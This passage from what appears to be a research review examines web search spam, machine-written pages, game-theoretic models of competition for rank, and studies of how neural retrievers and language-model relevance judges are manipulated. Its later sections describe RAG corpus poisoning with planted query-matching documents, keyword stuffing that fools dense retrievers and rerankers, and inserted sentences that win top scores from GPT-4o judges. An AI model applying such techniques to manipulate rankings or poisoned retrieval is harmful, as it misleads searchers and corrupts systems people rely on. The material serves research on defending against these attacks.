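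Nobody earns money from ranking high on ChatNoir, so spammers study Google and Bing and tailor their pages to them. Bevendorff and colleagues suggest that BM25, the ranking method ChatNoir uses, may ignore many of the features that make those pages look relevant to a more advanced engine. If shoppers used ChatNoir, spammers would study BM25 instead, much as they exploited word matching in the 1990s.

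The search engines also use different collections. Google and Bing search the live web, which gains new spam sites every day. ChatNoir searches a fixed collection of popular pages from 2022, so it could not return a spam site that first appeared in 2023. Most of the spam sites in the study were short-lived, so they had little time to become popular enough for such a collection.

ChatNoir also found fewer reviews of any kind. We can adjust for this by dividing each engine's share of affiliate pages by its share of reviews, which gives 0.54 for Google (29/54), 0.71 for Bing (42/59) and 0.46 for ChatNoir (18/39). Google's share of affiliate pages is 61% higher than ChatNoir's before this adjustment and only 16% higher after it. The adjustment is crude, since some affiliate pages are not reviews, but it suggests that ChatNoir returned fewer affiliate pages largely because it found fewer reviews.

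ChatNoir often returned shops instead. Shops made up half of its 30 most frequent sites, against 31% of Google's. The researchers classed none of ChatNoir's 30 as an authentic reviewer, and only one of Google's, so neither engine served careful shoppers well. Even BM25 returned affiliate pages at nearly eight times their rate in the collection. To find out which kind of ranking is easier to manipulate, researchers would need a controlled experiment in which both rank the same pages and face the same attacks.

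### Coding questions

*The enshittification of online search?* examines a very different kind of query: common questions about the programming language Python. In October 2023 its researchers collected 1,467 of these from Google's autocomplete suggestions and ran them on Google, Bing and Apple's search service. They assumed that Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers vote on each other's answers, usually has the best advice, so a good engine should put it near the top.

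Stack Overflow's average position was 1.9 on Bing, 2.8 on Google and 3.6 on Apple. Apple returns only three results, so the researchers counted a missing Stack Overflow page as fourth. Bing ranked the forum first for 61.2% of the questions, compared with 19.4% for Google. The researchers noticed many obscure sites in Google's results. In their experience, such sites often bury the answer in long text among advertisements.

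The result depends heavily on the assumption about Stack Overflow. Bing often copied code from the forum straight into its results page, which suggests that Microsoft had deliberately favoured it. The researchers took this as a sign that Microsoft shared their view of the forum's quality, but it also means the test may partly measure a business decision. The test would count another site's answer to a simple question about lists against the engine, even if that answer was just as good.

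The report dates from December 2025, but its data are a single snapshot from more than two years earlier, so they cannot show a trend. They do show that how Google compares with Bing depends on the query. Google had less spam than Bing in product searches but did worse on this test in searches for coding advice.

### Unreliable sites and missing warnings

The best evidence on how results changed after September 2023 comes from Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*. They took 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media, often to urge others to search for something, and ran them all on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. They then used existing quality ratings of websites to score the first page of results from 0 to 1. A site known for health misinformation scored 0.

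The average score was 0.782 in the first round and 0.792 in the last. Google completed three broad ranking updates and two spam updates during the study. Only about a third of the pages it returned for a query in one round were still there in the next, roughly five months later, but the new pages came from sites of about the same quality.

This period includes the March 2024 changes, which Google credited with cutting low-quality, unoriginal content by 45%. The audit shows no sign of such a large improvement, but its nearly constant average doesn't refute Google's figure. The ratings apply to whole sites, so they wouldn't reflect a decline in a site's own pages or a coupon section that a newspaper had rented out. A shift from one obscure content farm to another might not affect them either.

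The audit also tracked one of the warnings that Google places above some results, which tells searchers that the results may not include reliable information on the topic. It appeared for only 301 of the 1.4 million queries in October 2023, for even fewer in March 2024, and for none from August 2024 onwards. Robertson and colleagues checked whether results had improved enough to make the warning unnecessary. For queries that had triggered it in both earlier rounds, the average score was 0.627 in March and 0.619 in September, so the results were still poor. One such query, about a conspiracy theory involving parasitic lizards, continued to return sites that supported the theory.

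The researchers then trained a model on the queries and results that had received warnings. It identified 29 to 58 times as many poor result pages as Google had marked, and that number stayed about the same after the warnings disappeared. Searchers therefore lost some protection while the results stayed much the same, and measuring only the ranking would miss that loss.

### Machine-written pages in the results

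Neither Bevendorff and colleagues nor the coding study could provide much evidence about language models, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. Researchers have since measured how much machine-written text is on the web and how much of it reaches search results.

The share of AI text in search results can be compared with its share on the web as a whole. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for errors made by AI-text detectors. The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It is higher among newer pages. In an archive snapshot from July 2026, Pew Research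 Center found signs of AI authorship in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release.

The most careful measurement of search results is of Bing. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 how-to articles between February and August 2025. They ran a detector on 15 pages from each site in the top 20 results and combined the scores to decide whether most of the site's text was machine-written. This was much more reliable than judging single pages. It wrongly flagged only 0.12% of test sites from 2014, before the models that generate such text existed.

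Of the 18,169 sites with enough text to judge, 13.6% were mostly machine-written. At least one such site appeared in the top ten for 43.8% of the queries. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, with a median position of 12 against 11. Both percentages are lower bounds, because the detector misses text from newer models. It caught none of the 67 test sites that the researchers built with a commercial website builder in September 2026.

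He and Govindan also found that the machine-written sites used familiar methods. Two thirds of those in Bing's results had existed before 2023, and a third of these had been dormant or almost empty until someone revived them. One revived address, which once belonged to a centre for governmental studies, now hosts articles on subjects ranging from weather to tattoos. Eighteen of the machine-written sites found in Bing's results and Common Crawl shared one advertising account and had published more than 290,000 articles between them. Each site credited all its articles to a single invented author.

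*Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025), an earlier version of this research, doesn't show that Bing favours machine-written sites. It found that 9.84% of sites in Bing's results were mostly machine-written, compared with 4.30% of a random sample of the web. But the random sample included sites from as far back as 2020, before most machine-written sites existed. Among sampled sites that the archive first recorded in 2024 or 2025, the share was 10.08%, about the same as in Bing's results.

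Google seems to do better at keeping AI-generated text away from the top of its results. *AI-Generated Content Does Not Perform In Search*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers articles in the first two pages of Google's results for 31,493 queries in June 2025. Graphite classed 14% of all these articles as AI-generated, but only 7% of the articles ranked first.

The true shares may be lower. Graphite reports that its detector wrongly flags 4.2% of human-written articles and misses 0.6% of machine-written ones. If $p$ is the true machine-written share, the detector should flag $0.994p+0.042(1-p)$ of all articles. A flagged share of 14% then implies a true share of about 10%, and the 7% flagged in first place implies about 3%. This assumes that the error rates hold for live pages, which is doubtful for text from newer models. Another Graphite study, *Pure AI Content Rarely Ranks*, puts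 wholly machine-written pages at about 3% of ordinary results but 8% in commerce, where a sale can pay for the page.

These numbers don't prove that Google recognises machine-written text, because any engine that favours well-linked sites would show less of it. Visokay and colleagues found such text on 27.5% of pages from the least well-linked sites and 11.6% of pages from the best-linked ones. The trend is also unclear, because Graphite changed detectors between finding 12% in May 2024 and 14% in June 2025.

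Even a rising share of machine-written pages would not show that results were getting worse, because these studies all measure whether a person or a machine wrote a page and don't check whether the page is correct. A language model may well explain how to descale a kettle better than a freelancer paid $3 for the article.

### Missing baselines and altered results

To show a long-term decline, researchers would need to run the same varied queries for many years and have people judge the results the same way each time. No such public record exists. The last large academic comparison of general search quality that *The enshittification of online search?* mentions used 2,000 German queries and data from 2011. Google regularly tests how satisfied people are with its results, but outsiders cannot treat a company's tests of its own product as neutral evidence. Researchers today also cannot recover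 the results Google showed for a query in 2015.

Researchers could start a record of search results now by collecting them automatically, as Bevendorff and colleagues did, but Google made this harder in 2026. PPC Land reported that on 26 August Google confirmed it would route links in its results through its own address, which hides their destinations from programs that read the page. In September, rank trackers, companies that run automated searches to tell site owners where their sites rank, began to receive false results.

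Nozzle, one of these companies, published the fullest account, *Poisoned Google SERPs* (a SERP is a search engine results page). Many of Nozzle's requests to Google began to fail on 13 September. From 20 September, some that got through returned pages that looked normal but listed the wrong sites. One search for "white label local seo", a service that marketing agencies resell, brought up a steakhouse in Wyoming and a directory of county health departments.

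Nozzle counts a page of results as altered if fewer than half of the sites that usually appear on it for that query appear anywhere in the results. By this test, 22.6% of the result sets it could judge between 13 September and 21 October had an altered first or second page, compared with 0.28% before. The share peaked at 43.5% on 30 September. *Google feeds rank trackers swapped results on 8% of pages, Nozzle finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes an earlier version of the study, which gave a figure of 8.0% before Nozzle added the second page of results to its count.

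AccuRanker, a competitor, independently found the same thing. It saw a sudden increase on 24 September, when more than a quarter of the queries it monitors returned a replaced first page. Its stored data show smaller episodes from late January 2026. Google seems to decide for each browser session whether to replace the results, since two identical searches at the same moment can get different ones. Both companies sell ranking data, and their figures depend on how each collects it, so they don't indicate how often other automated searches get altered results. Neither company suggests that ordinary searchers see altered results.

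By mid-October Google had made no public statement, according to Rijo. AccuRanker thinks Google may be trying to stop companies from copying its results in bulk for AI answer engines, and affecting rank trackers unintentionally. Google's *Why we’re taking legal action against SerpApi’s unlawful scraping* accuses SerpApi, which sells data from Google's results, of disguising its programs and reselling content that Google licenses from others. *Google's AI Distillation Reports Add New Context To SERP Poisoning* (Montti, 2026) connects the altered results with Google's efforts against distillation, which means training one AI model on the output of another. If the trackers are right, Google is using a form of cloaking itself, because it shows visitors it suspects are programs a different page from the one people see.

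Altered results are worse for research than blocked requests, because a researcher may not notice them. According to Nozzle, social networks and forums tend to replace the usual sites. A study that counted affiliate links could therefore record a fall in spam, and one that checked relevance could record a collapse in it, when searchers had experienced neither. Rank trackers detect the change by comparing each query's results with its recent history. About two thirds of the affected queries had their usual sites back within three days. A researcher who runs each query once has no history to compare, and one who collects results every two weeks might mistake an altered page for a real change.

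Commercial estimates of website traffic are a poor substitute. Pagadala (2026), in *User First Intelligence*, compared two analytics companies' figures for the same new section of a telecoms website. One company's estimate of monthly visits was 7.5 to 27.1 times the other's, depending on the date. For other sections, the gap was smaller, and sometimes the other company's estimate was higher, so no fixed correction would reconcile them.

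European law may offer researchers a better source of data. *The enshittification of online search?* points out that the EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to offer rival search engines data on rankings, queries, clicks and views, and that the Digital Services Act has rules on data access for researchers. With such data, researchers could track search quality from now on without scraping, but they still could not tell whether Google was better ten years ago.

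## Why does manipulation return after every fix?

Bevendorff and colleagues recorded a year of product searches, during which affiliate pages dropped out of Google's results after an update and gradually returned before the next one. Keyword stuffing, link farms and content farms had followed a similar pattern over longer periods. Each fix made one method less profitable, but a high rank was still worth money, so site owners looked for another.

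### Goodhart's law and the cost of a trick

Word counts stop being good evidence of a page's subject once page owners choose words to rank higher. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people gain by scoring well on it.

An illustrative example with invented numbers makes this more exact. Suppose a ranker gives a page the score

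$$\text{score}=q+w\,m$$

where $q$ is the page's quality in points, $m$ is the number of tricks its owner has used, and $w$ is the weight the ranker accidentally gives to each trick. A point of quality costs the owner 4, a trick costs 1, and $w$ is 0.5.

Raising the score by one point takes 4 units of budget through quality but only 2 through tricks, since it takes two tricks. With a budget of 8, the owner can reach a score of 2 with quality or 4 with tricks, so an owner who cares only about rank will spend everything on tricks. If engineers lower the weight to 0.3, a point takes about 3.3 units through tricks, which is still less than through quality. Quality takes less budget than tricks only when $1/w$ is greater than 4, so the weight has to fall below 0.25.

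If AI then cuts the cost of a trick to 0.1, the weight must fall below 0.025 for the ranker to stay safe. A weight of 0.2 was safe before, but a point of score now costs 0.5 through tricks and 4 through quality. Manipulation therefore returns even though nobody has changed the ranker or invented a new trick.

A language model cuts the cost of writing a plausible review much more than the cost of testing ten air purifiers. If AI cut the costs of manipulation and quality by the same factor, the threshold would stay at 0.25, because it depends only on their ratio.

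Engineers can't set every such weight to zero, because the same signals help to rank honest pages. An engine that ignored the words on a page would be useless. When one signal becomes hard to fake, owners can turn to the next easiest. The example assumes that the value of each trick stays constant, which is not the case in BM25.

### Authors as players

The example has one owner, but real owners compete with each other. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) describes the web as a setting where authors want high ranks and edit their documents in response to the rankings they see. Researchers study this with game theory, treating authors as players and the ranker as the rule that decides who wins. Kurland and Tennenholtz argue that the consequences go well beyond the need to fight spam, since honest authors respond to rankings too.

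Most ranking methods rest on the probability ranking principle, which says that an engine should order documents by how likely they are to be relevant. This serves readers best if they all value results in the same way, if the relevance of one document doesn't depend on the others, and if the collection doesn't change. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017) drop the last condition and study what happens when authors change their documents in response to rankings.

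In the simplest case Ben Basat and colleagues study, two authors each write a page on one topic. Two thirds of searches concern topic A and one third topic B, and an author gets a reader's visit only by ranking first. If both write about A, they split its readers, so each gets a third of all readers. An author who moved to B would also get a third, so neither has a reason to move, and people searching for B may find nothing. Readers would do 1.5 times as well if each author covered a different topic. This ratio of the best possible outcome to the worst stable one is called the price of anarchy. The researchers prove that no ranking rule can guarantee a lower ratio for every mix of searches in this setting, so the probability ranking principle is as good as any by this measure.

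The principle can fail when an author may cover both topics on one page. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gets 0.9 of the full value from a mixed page, because part of it is about something else. The principle always ranks a page only about A above a mixed page for searches on A. An author who switched to a mixed page while a rival wrote about A would therefore win only the searches for B and earn 0.3, less than the third they get by staying with A. Both authors may therefore stay with A, in which case the average reader gets 0.67.

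In this example, the engine improves the collection by sometimes putting the less relevant page first. If it tosses a coin between the two kinds of page when someone searches for A, a mixed page earns 0.6 against the same rival. Both authors end up writing mixed pages, and every reader gets 0.9.

This result assumes that authors earn exactly as much as readers benefit, so it excludes fake reviewers who earn commissions from misled buyers. It is therefore not evidence that random ranking deters spam, but it does show that a ranker can assess every page correctly and still give honest authors poor incentives.

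### Does the competition settle down?

A competition has settled when it reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no author can gain by changing only their own page. Ben-Porat et al. (2018), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, prove that authors in their model always reach an equilibrium under the probability ranking principle if they keep making changes that improve their own results. Authors may not reach one under other ranking methods.

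*The Search for Stability* (Madmon, Pipano and colleagues, 2023) adds the realistic condition that page authors want to stay close to what they originally wrote. Under this condition, the same principle often fails to produce an equilibrium. For example, suppose only first place has any value, and two authors take turns adjusting their pages slightly further towards the query. Eventually first place is not worth another adjustment, and one author goes back to the original text. The other can then move back towards their own original text and still rank first, which makes it worthwhile for the first author to compete again. The paper proposes a "relative ranking principle" as a more stable alternative.

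Other features of modern search also make an equilibrium harder to reach. Engines often try to cover several aspects of a query, such as the price and colour of a phone. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) finds that two representative methods for doing this can leave authors with no equilibrium. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) cites earlier work in which adding more variants of a query made an equilibrium impossible. AI answer engines that turn one question into several searches may have the same effect.

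*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct model of AI answers. Authors gain when the engine cites them and lose by drifting from their original text. The answer blends the retrieved pages with the engine's own knowledge, so one author's edit can change the answer that all the authors are trying to match. If the engine cites only the page closest to its answer, some of these games have no equilibrium. When the chance of a citation instead fell gradually with distance, simulations usually reached a stable state, though not always. The stable systems did not necessarily serve people better, and in some cases the combined benefit to readers and authors was much lower.

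Stability is a poor goal by itself because authors may settle on bad pages. It also lasts only until the ranking function changes, since, as Ben Basat and colleagues point out, the change creates a new game, possibly with new equilibria. An update that makes the current pages unprofitable gives their authors a reason to start experimenting again.

### Copying the winner

This is hard to study on the live web, where pages, rankers and searches all change at once. *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) used a controlled competition instead. Fifty-two students wrote texts of up to 150 words for 31 queries, such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet". Each student competed for three queries, usually against four others, over eight rounds. After each round they saw their rivals' texts and the ranking, but they never learned how the ranker worked. High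 ranks earned extra credit for the exam.

Losers gradually made their texts more like the winner's in the share of query words, the variety of vocabulary and the use of common words such as "the", although nobody had told them that the ranker measured these things. In rounds where a new author took first place, a program given only the changes in the texts correctly classified 87.8% of the candidates as winners or losers. Predicting that every candidate would lose would have been right 75.3% of the time.

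Raifer and colleagues also prove that copying the winner makes sense for authors who know little. Suppose scores peak at some ideal amount of a feature and fall off on either side. If a text with three query words loses to one with six, the ideal must be more than three, so using fewer can't help, and moving towards six is the easiest sensible guess. The winner has no reason to change anything. The real ranker was more complicated, but the students behaved much as predicted.

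The share of texts that people judged relevant fell over the eight rounds, partly because of the study's design. From the second round on, the ranker rewarded texts for differing from a relevant example that all the students had received, and some students responded by adding irrelevant material.

Keyword stuffing declined until round five, when the researchers raised the reward for first place and stopped rewarding fourth and fifth place. After that it rose. A weak penalty applied throughout. If at least four of five human judges called a text stuffed, it had a 50% chance of swapping places with the text below it.

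### Language models as authors

Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025), in *CSP*, replaced the students with small language models. Four or five copies of the same model competed for each of 30 commercial queries over 30 rounds. Each copy had a different persona, such as a professional editor or an English teacher. The researchers compared the models with students from an earlier contest, who had competed in groups of four for seven rounds.

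The models copied winners too, and their texts were more alike than the students'. After seven rounds, the students' contest averaged 3.8 different texts out of four, while the two comparable model contests averaged 3.75 and 3.6. The difference is small, but it grew in some longer contests. When Google's Gemma 2 wrote the texts, only about half of the five were still different from one another. Copies of one model naturally write alike, so websites that use different models might converge less.

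Despite the copying, judges usually found the models' top-ranked texts acceptable. Three people labelled each text as acceptable, stuffed with keywords or spam. On average, 2.3 to 2.7 of them accepted the models' texts, compared with 2.05 to 2.15 for the students' (after adjusting for a larger panel). The models' texts were slightly less relevant, and in the five-author contests their quality fell slightly over time. Telling the models not to copy produced more variety but lower quality and relevance in most rounds. Mordo and colleagues suggest that the top text is often the more relevant one, so an author who is forbidden to imitate it loses a good example.

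The choice of author model affected the contests more than the choice of ranker, even though the rankers included BM25 and dense retrievers. Switching from keyword to neural ranking is therefore unlikely to stop authors from copying each other.

Authors can also train a model to write text that ranks well. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of texts that a ranker had placed at the top and bottom of a list, and trained models to write more like the top ones. The models never received the ranker's scores or details of how it worked. They consistently beat models that were only given written instructions, and they also did well with rankers they had not trained on. Some of what an author learns about one ranker will therefore still apply after an update, and keeping the formula secret gives limited protection when its results are public.

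To measure Goodhart's law directly, *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) used three different language models, one each to rank pages, rewrite them and judge their quality. The experiment ran for 20 rounds on 20 queries in each of six areas, including shopping, news and general web questions. In each round, a simple statistical model found the five features that best distinguished top-ranked pages, such as length or the number of statistics. The rewriting model, instructed to keep the facts unchanged, then revised about 29% of the other pages to match those features more closely.

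Gao and colleagues measured the correlation between a page's quality and its closeness to the winning profile, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It fell in all six areas, including from 0.202 to 0.095 for web questions and from 0.110 to 0.063 for shopping. In three areas, they also ran a control in which the model rewrote pages towards random features. The correlation then barely changed for shopping and debate questions, and fell by 0.036 for news, compared with 0.104 when authors followed the ranker.

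The winning features became a worse guide to quality, as Goodhart's law predicts, but they had been a weak guide from the start. Average quality hardly changed in several areas and rose in shopping. The pages didn't become much more alike, perhaps because their authors followed general features instead of copying one winner. The experiment tested only a mild form of manipulation, since the page authors were not supposed to invent anything.

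### When rivals can attack an AI ranker

A language model that compares several pages at once gives page owners a new way to manipulate rankings. In ordinary retrieval, changing a page affects only that page's own score. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, points out that the model reads a manipulated page alongside competing pages, so the manipulated page can also change how the model treats the others. Owners may also gain by using the ranker's own model, apart from any general preference for machine-written text. Nachimovsky and colleagues found that a language model was better at promoting a page when the ranker ran on the same model.

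Hu asks when two competing shops would choose not to attack. If neither attacks, they share the market equally. An attack costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$. If only one shop succeeds, it takes the whole market. If both succeed, the answers become so poor that users leave, and the shops share a market worth a fraction $\beta$ of its original value. One shop's profits in a single round are shown below, using the illustrative values $p = 0.5$, $c = 0.02$ and $\beta = 0.4$.

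| | Rival holds back | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Shop holds back | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Shop attacks | 0.73 | 0.405 |

Attacking pays better whatever the rival does, yet both shops earn less when both attack than when neither does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the game continues indefinitely, fear of retaliation may keep the peace. Suppose that after one attack, the rival attacks in every later round. If a shop values next round's profit at $\delta$ times this round's, it will hold back only if

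$$\delta\ge\frac{p-2c}{p+(1-\beta)p^2}$$

With these numbers, $\delta$ must be at least 0.71. Raising the cost of an attack to 0.1 lowers this threshold to 0.46, so even fairly impatient shops refrain from attacking. Cutting the cost to 0.002 raises the threshold to 0.76. If the rival retaliates only once and then forgives, the condition becomes $\delta\ge 1-2c/p$, which gives a threshold of 0.92 at the original cost.

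Making attacks less reliable can increase the incentive to attack. With $\delta$ at 0.6 and the other values unchanged, the total gain from starting a fight is 0.036 of one round's market when attacks succeed 90% of the time, and 0.089 when they succeed 56% of the time. The gain is larger because weaker attacks damage the market less often, which makes retaliation less of a deterrent. Success has to fall to about 11% before holding back becomes the better choice. If attackers can choose how strong an attack to use at the same cost, a defence that caps success at 60% has no effect, because they already prefer 56%.

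Restraint is also harder to sustain among many rivals. If ten shops each hold a tenth of the market under the same rules, a lone attacker can win the other nine tenths, and the threshold for $\delta$ rises to about 0.96. Hu argues that holding back becomes easier once many shops attack, because each attacker gains less. But by then restraint has already failed, and Hu's formula for several attackers gives each of them more than the two-shop payoffs would.

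The model's assumption that shops can see each other's attacks is also optimistic. Real owners see only rankings, citations and visitor numbers, so they may not know whom to punish. An attack may also cost very little compared with the prize. Hu cites experiments that spent $15 to $450 on running models, and $450 is less than half a percent of a $100,000 market. Restraint among rivals is therefore unlikely to protect AI search unless the search company adds its own penalties.

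### When competition helps

Competition for rank can also improve pages. In the example with quality and tricks, an owner will put all their resources into quality as soon as it becomes the more efficient way to raise rank. Stronger competition then gives readers better pages, though it gives them more tricks when tricks are more efficient. Copying can spread a clear explanation as easily as a keyword-stuffed paragraph. The steady quality in the experiments with language models supports this, at least for authors who are not trying to deceive anyone.

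Search companies can also make tricks expensive by penalising them, without finding the perfect weight for every signal. Suppose a trick costs 0.1 to make and has a 20% chance of being caught, with a penalty that costs the owner 10. The expected cost is then 2.1. At the original weight of 0.5, a point of score costs 4.2 through tricks and 4 through quality, so quality is slightly cheaper even though AI has made the trick itself almost free.

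Uncertainty also deters manipulation, because an owner who doesn't know which change raised a page's rank has to pay for more experiments, some of which will fail. But penalties have to be reasonably accurate. If the engine punishes honest owners as often as manipulators, honesty is no safer and the penalties stop deterring manipulation.

If a new site needs months to rank, a spammer has to pay for it before earning anything, but a slow penalty lets the spammer profit before being caught. A machine-written site that costs $100 and earns $50 a month has paid for itself after two months, and if Google removes it after six, the owner has made a $200 profit. An established newspaper or shop would lose years of reputation if Google removed it, so the threat of removal deters it much more than a spammer who can register another domain the next day.

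## Do neural models resist manipulation better than keyword ranking?

A search company needs penalties only for tricks that work. If its ranking model could detect that a page stuffed with query words had nothing useful on it, stuffing would not help the page rank, and the company would not need to catch the owner. BM25 cannot detect this because it only counts words. Neural models might be able to, because they also use meaning and context.

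Neural models have resisted manipulation better than keyword ranking in only some experiments so far. Planting texts that repeat the query harms dense retrievers about as much as BM25, and rerankers often rank such texts highly too. Some large language models are barely affected by repeated query words, but still give top scores to good passages with unrelated sentences inserted. Neural models are also open to attacks that do not work on BM25 at all.

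Bevendorff and colleagues found low levels of spam on ChatNoir, their BM25 engine, but spammers had no reason to target it, so this finding does not show whether neural models resist manipulation better than keyword ranking. Controlled experiments provide better evidence.

### Five planted documents

In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared BM25 with BGE-small, a small dense retriever, under corpus poisoning, which means adding texts to a searchable collection so that they are retrieved for chosen queries. They used two public test collections: SciFact, with 5,183 scientific documents and 300 queries, and NFCorpus, with 3,633 medical documents and 323 queries. For each query in turn, they added five documents that contained the query followed by unrelated text. They measured ranking quality with nDCG@10,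 a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant texts appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Collection | Retriever | Score before | Score after | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | BM25 | 0.662 | 0.255 | 61.5% |
| SciFact | BGE-small | 0.713 | 0.271 | 62.0% |
| NFCorpus | BM25 | 0.308 | 0.181 | 41.2% |
| NFCorpus | BGE-small | 0.345 | 0.205 | 40.6% |

BGE-small ranked better than BM25 both before and after the attack, but the attack cost each of them the same share of its score.

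This close match partly results from how nDCG is calculated. A relevant text in position $r$ scores $1/\log_2(r+1)$, which is 1 for first place and about 0.36 for sixth. Suppose a query has one relevant text, as is usual in SciFact, and the retriever originally ranked it first. If the five planted documents take the top five places, the text drops to sixth and the score falls by 64%. A text that started second drops to seventh, and the score falls by 47%. Losses of about 62% are therefore close to the largest that five documents can cause. Because both retrievers failed almost completely, the SciFact test cannot show which would better resist a weaker attack.

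The relevant texts usually dropped below the planted documents but stayed in the list, where a patient reader could find them. With BM25, 80% of SciFact queries had a relevant document in the top ten before the attack and 74% did afterwards.

BM25 and BGE-small did differ in a variant of the attack where the planted documents contained only the query. BM25's score on NFCorpus hardly changed from the first attack, at about 0.177, while BGE-small's fell to 0.137, a loss of 60% compared with BM25's 43%. This is probably because a text identical to the query gets almost the same vector as the query, so its similarity is close to the maximum and no honest document can beat it. Adding other text moves the vector away. In BM25, one mention of each word adds only moderately to the score, so an honest document that uses the words several times can rank higher.

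Sung and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the exact query. This is realistic for "best air purifier", which thousands of people type, but less so for a long question. To test an attacker who knows only part of the query, they used a hybrid retriever that combines the rankings of BM25 and latent semantic analysis, an older method of turning texts into vectors. For 162 long SciFact queries, planted documents containing two random words from the query, about a fifth of its significant words, reached the top ten 39.5% of the time. With four words, they reached it 89.5% of the time.

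The experiment also leaves out much of what a search engine does. The collections are tiny compared with the web, the ranking uses no links or clicks, and BGE-small is the only pretrained neural model. The planted documents are crude enough for a person to spot at once.

A simple filter could remove documents that match the query too well. Sung and colleagues tried rejecting any document that contained more than a set share of the query's words, counting rare words more heavily. With the hybrid retriever and a limit of 95%, this removed every planted document that repeated the whole query. When there was no attack, the filter lowered the score only slightly on SciFact, from 0.465 to 0.440, but halved it on NFCorpus, from 0.267 to 0.134. NFCorpus queries have only about 2.5 significant words on average, so a good document will often contain them all.

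Attackers who used only four of the query's words still got into the top ten for 78% of SciFact queries. Lowering the filter's limit to 40% reduced this to about 5%, but the score without an attack fell to 0.082, which makes the search nearly useless. The filter flags the same close matches that the retriever uses as evidence of relevance.

### Nonsense and inserted sentences

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested more kinds of model on web search queries. They used five dense retrievers, four rerankers and two large language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 8B, acting as "relevance judges". A judge reads a query and a passage and scores the passage from 0 to 3. Researchers use judges to evaluate search systems, but a search engine could use the same scores to rank pages.

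In one attack, the researchers strung random words together and put the query at the start, once or several times. In another, they inserted a random sentence from elsewhere into a passage relevant to the query. The table gives the range across models of each type.

| Model type | What counts as success | Nonsense with the query once | Nonsense with the query three times | Relevant passage with an unrelated first sentence |
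|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense retrievers | First place in the whole collection | 0.4–20.4% | 22.7–47.8% | 2.5–9.9% |
| Rerankers | First place in a shortlist of about 100 | 4.5–16.7% | 20.2–39.0% | 0–7.2% |
| GPT-4o | Top score | 0% | 0% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Top score | 0% | 0% | 22.6% |

Keyword stuffing, an old web spam technique, also works on dense retrievers and rerankers. Repeating the query makes it much more effective. BGE-large ranked nonsense text first 3.5% of the time when the text contained one copy of the query and 38.6% of the time when it contained three. Larger models were not reliably safer, as the large version of the reranker MonoT5 ranked nonsense first more often than the base version.

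Most of the dense retrievers and rerankers were also easier to fool with random words than with a coherent passage on another subject. Tamber and Lin suggest that the query has more influence when the rest of the text has no clear meaning. They did not test BM25, but it ignores word order, so it would give nonsense the same score as a sensible passage with the same word counts.

GPT-4o did far better on nonsense but gave the top score to more than half of the relevant passages with an inserted sentence. Many of these scores were too high by only one point. The scale reserves 3 for a passage devoted to the query and gives 2 to one whose answer is partly hidden in other material, so a 2 would be reasonable for these passages. The test of the retrievers and rerankers was also harder for the attacker, because the altered passage had to beat the original to come first. It reached their top five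 between 33% and 74% of the time.

Even so, a spammer could copy a good answer, add a sentence promoting a product, and keep most of the answer's rank. GPT-4o still gave the top score to 41% of passages with a potentially hateful sentence inserted, compared with 63% of those with a neutral sentence of similar length.

BM25 would do no better. Adding a 15-word sentence with no query words to a passage of average length, about 58 words in this collection, changes only the length discount. With $k_1$ at 1.2 and $b$ at 0.75, a query word that occurs once keeps about 90% of its contribution to the score.

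Tamber and Lin also trained a classifier to detect such insertions. It usually missed fewer than 1% of the passages with an inserted sentence, but it missed 8.9% in a collection of COVID-19 research. It wrongly flagged 3.2% of passages in a financial collection written partly by forum users. A version trained on hateful sentences missed between 12% and 26% of passages with ordinary inserted sentences, which an advertiser's would probably resemble.

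### Why studies of language-model judges disagree

An earlier study, *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024), found language-model judges much easier to fool with query words. It tested nine models with three prompts each, on passages made by inserting the query into 100 random words. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these passages the top score.

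They had noticed the problem while comparing the models' scores with human judgements. Passages that GPT-4 wrongly labelled relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly labelled irrelevant. Most of the models also labelled too many passages relevant. People had judged a third of the passages relevant, while Cohere's Command-R+ labelled between 70% and 84% of them relevant, depending on the prompt.

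The two studies disagree mainly because they tested different models. Alaofi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and found it highly resistant, especially to nonsense, so the studies agree on the one model they share. GPT-4o is the newer of the two OpenAI models, which suggests that a weakness can shrink greatly between generations. This also makes results from 2024 models a poor guide to current ones.

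How easily GPT-4 is fooled also depends on the prompt, so no single figure can describe it. GPT-4 was less easily fooled when the prompt asked it to explain its score or to consider how useful the passage would be for a report. Prompt differences cannot explain why GPT-4o did so well for Tamber and Lin, however, because they took their prompt from the earlier study.

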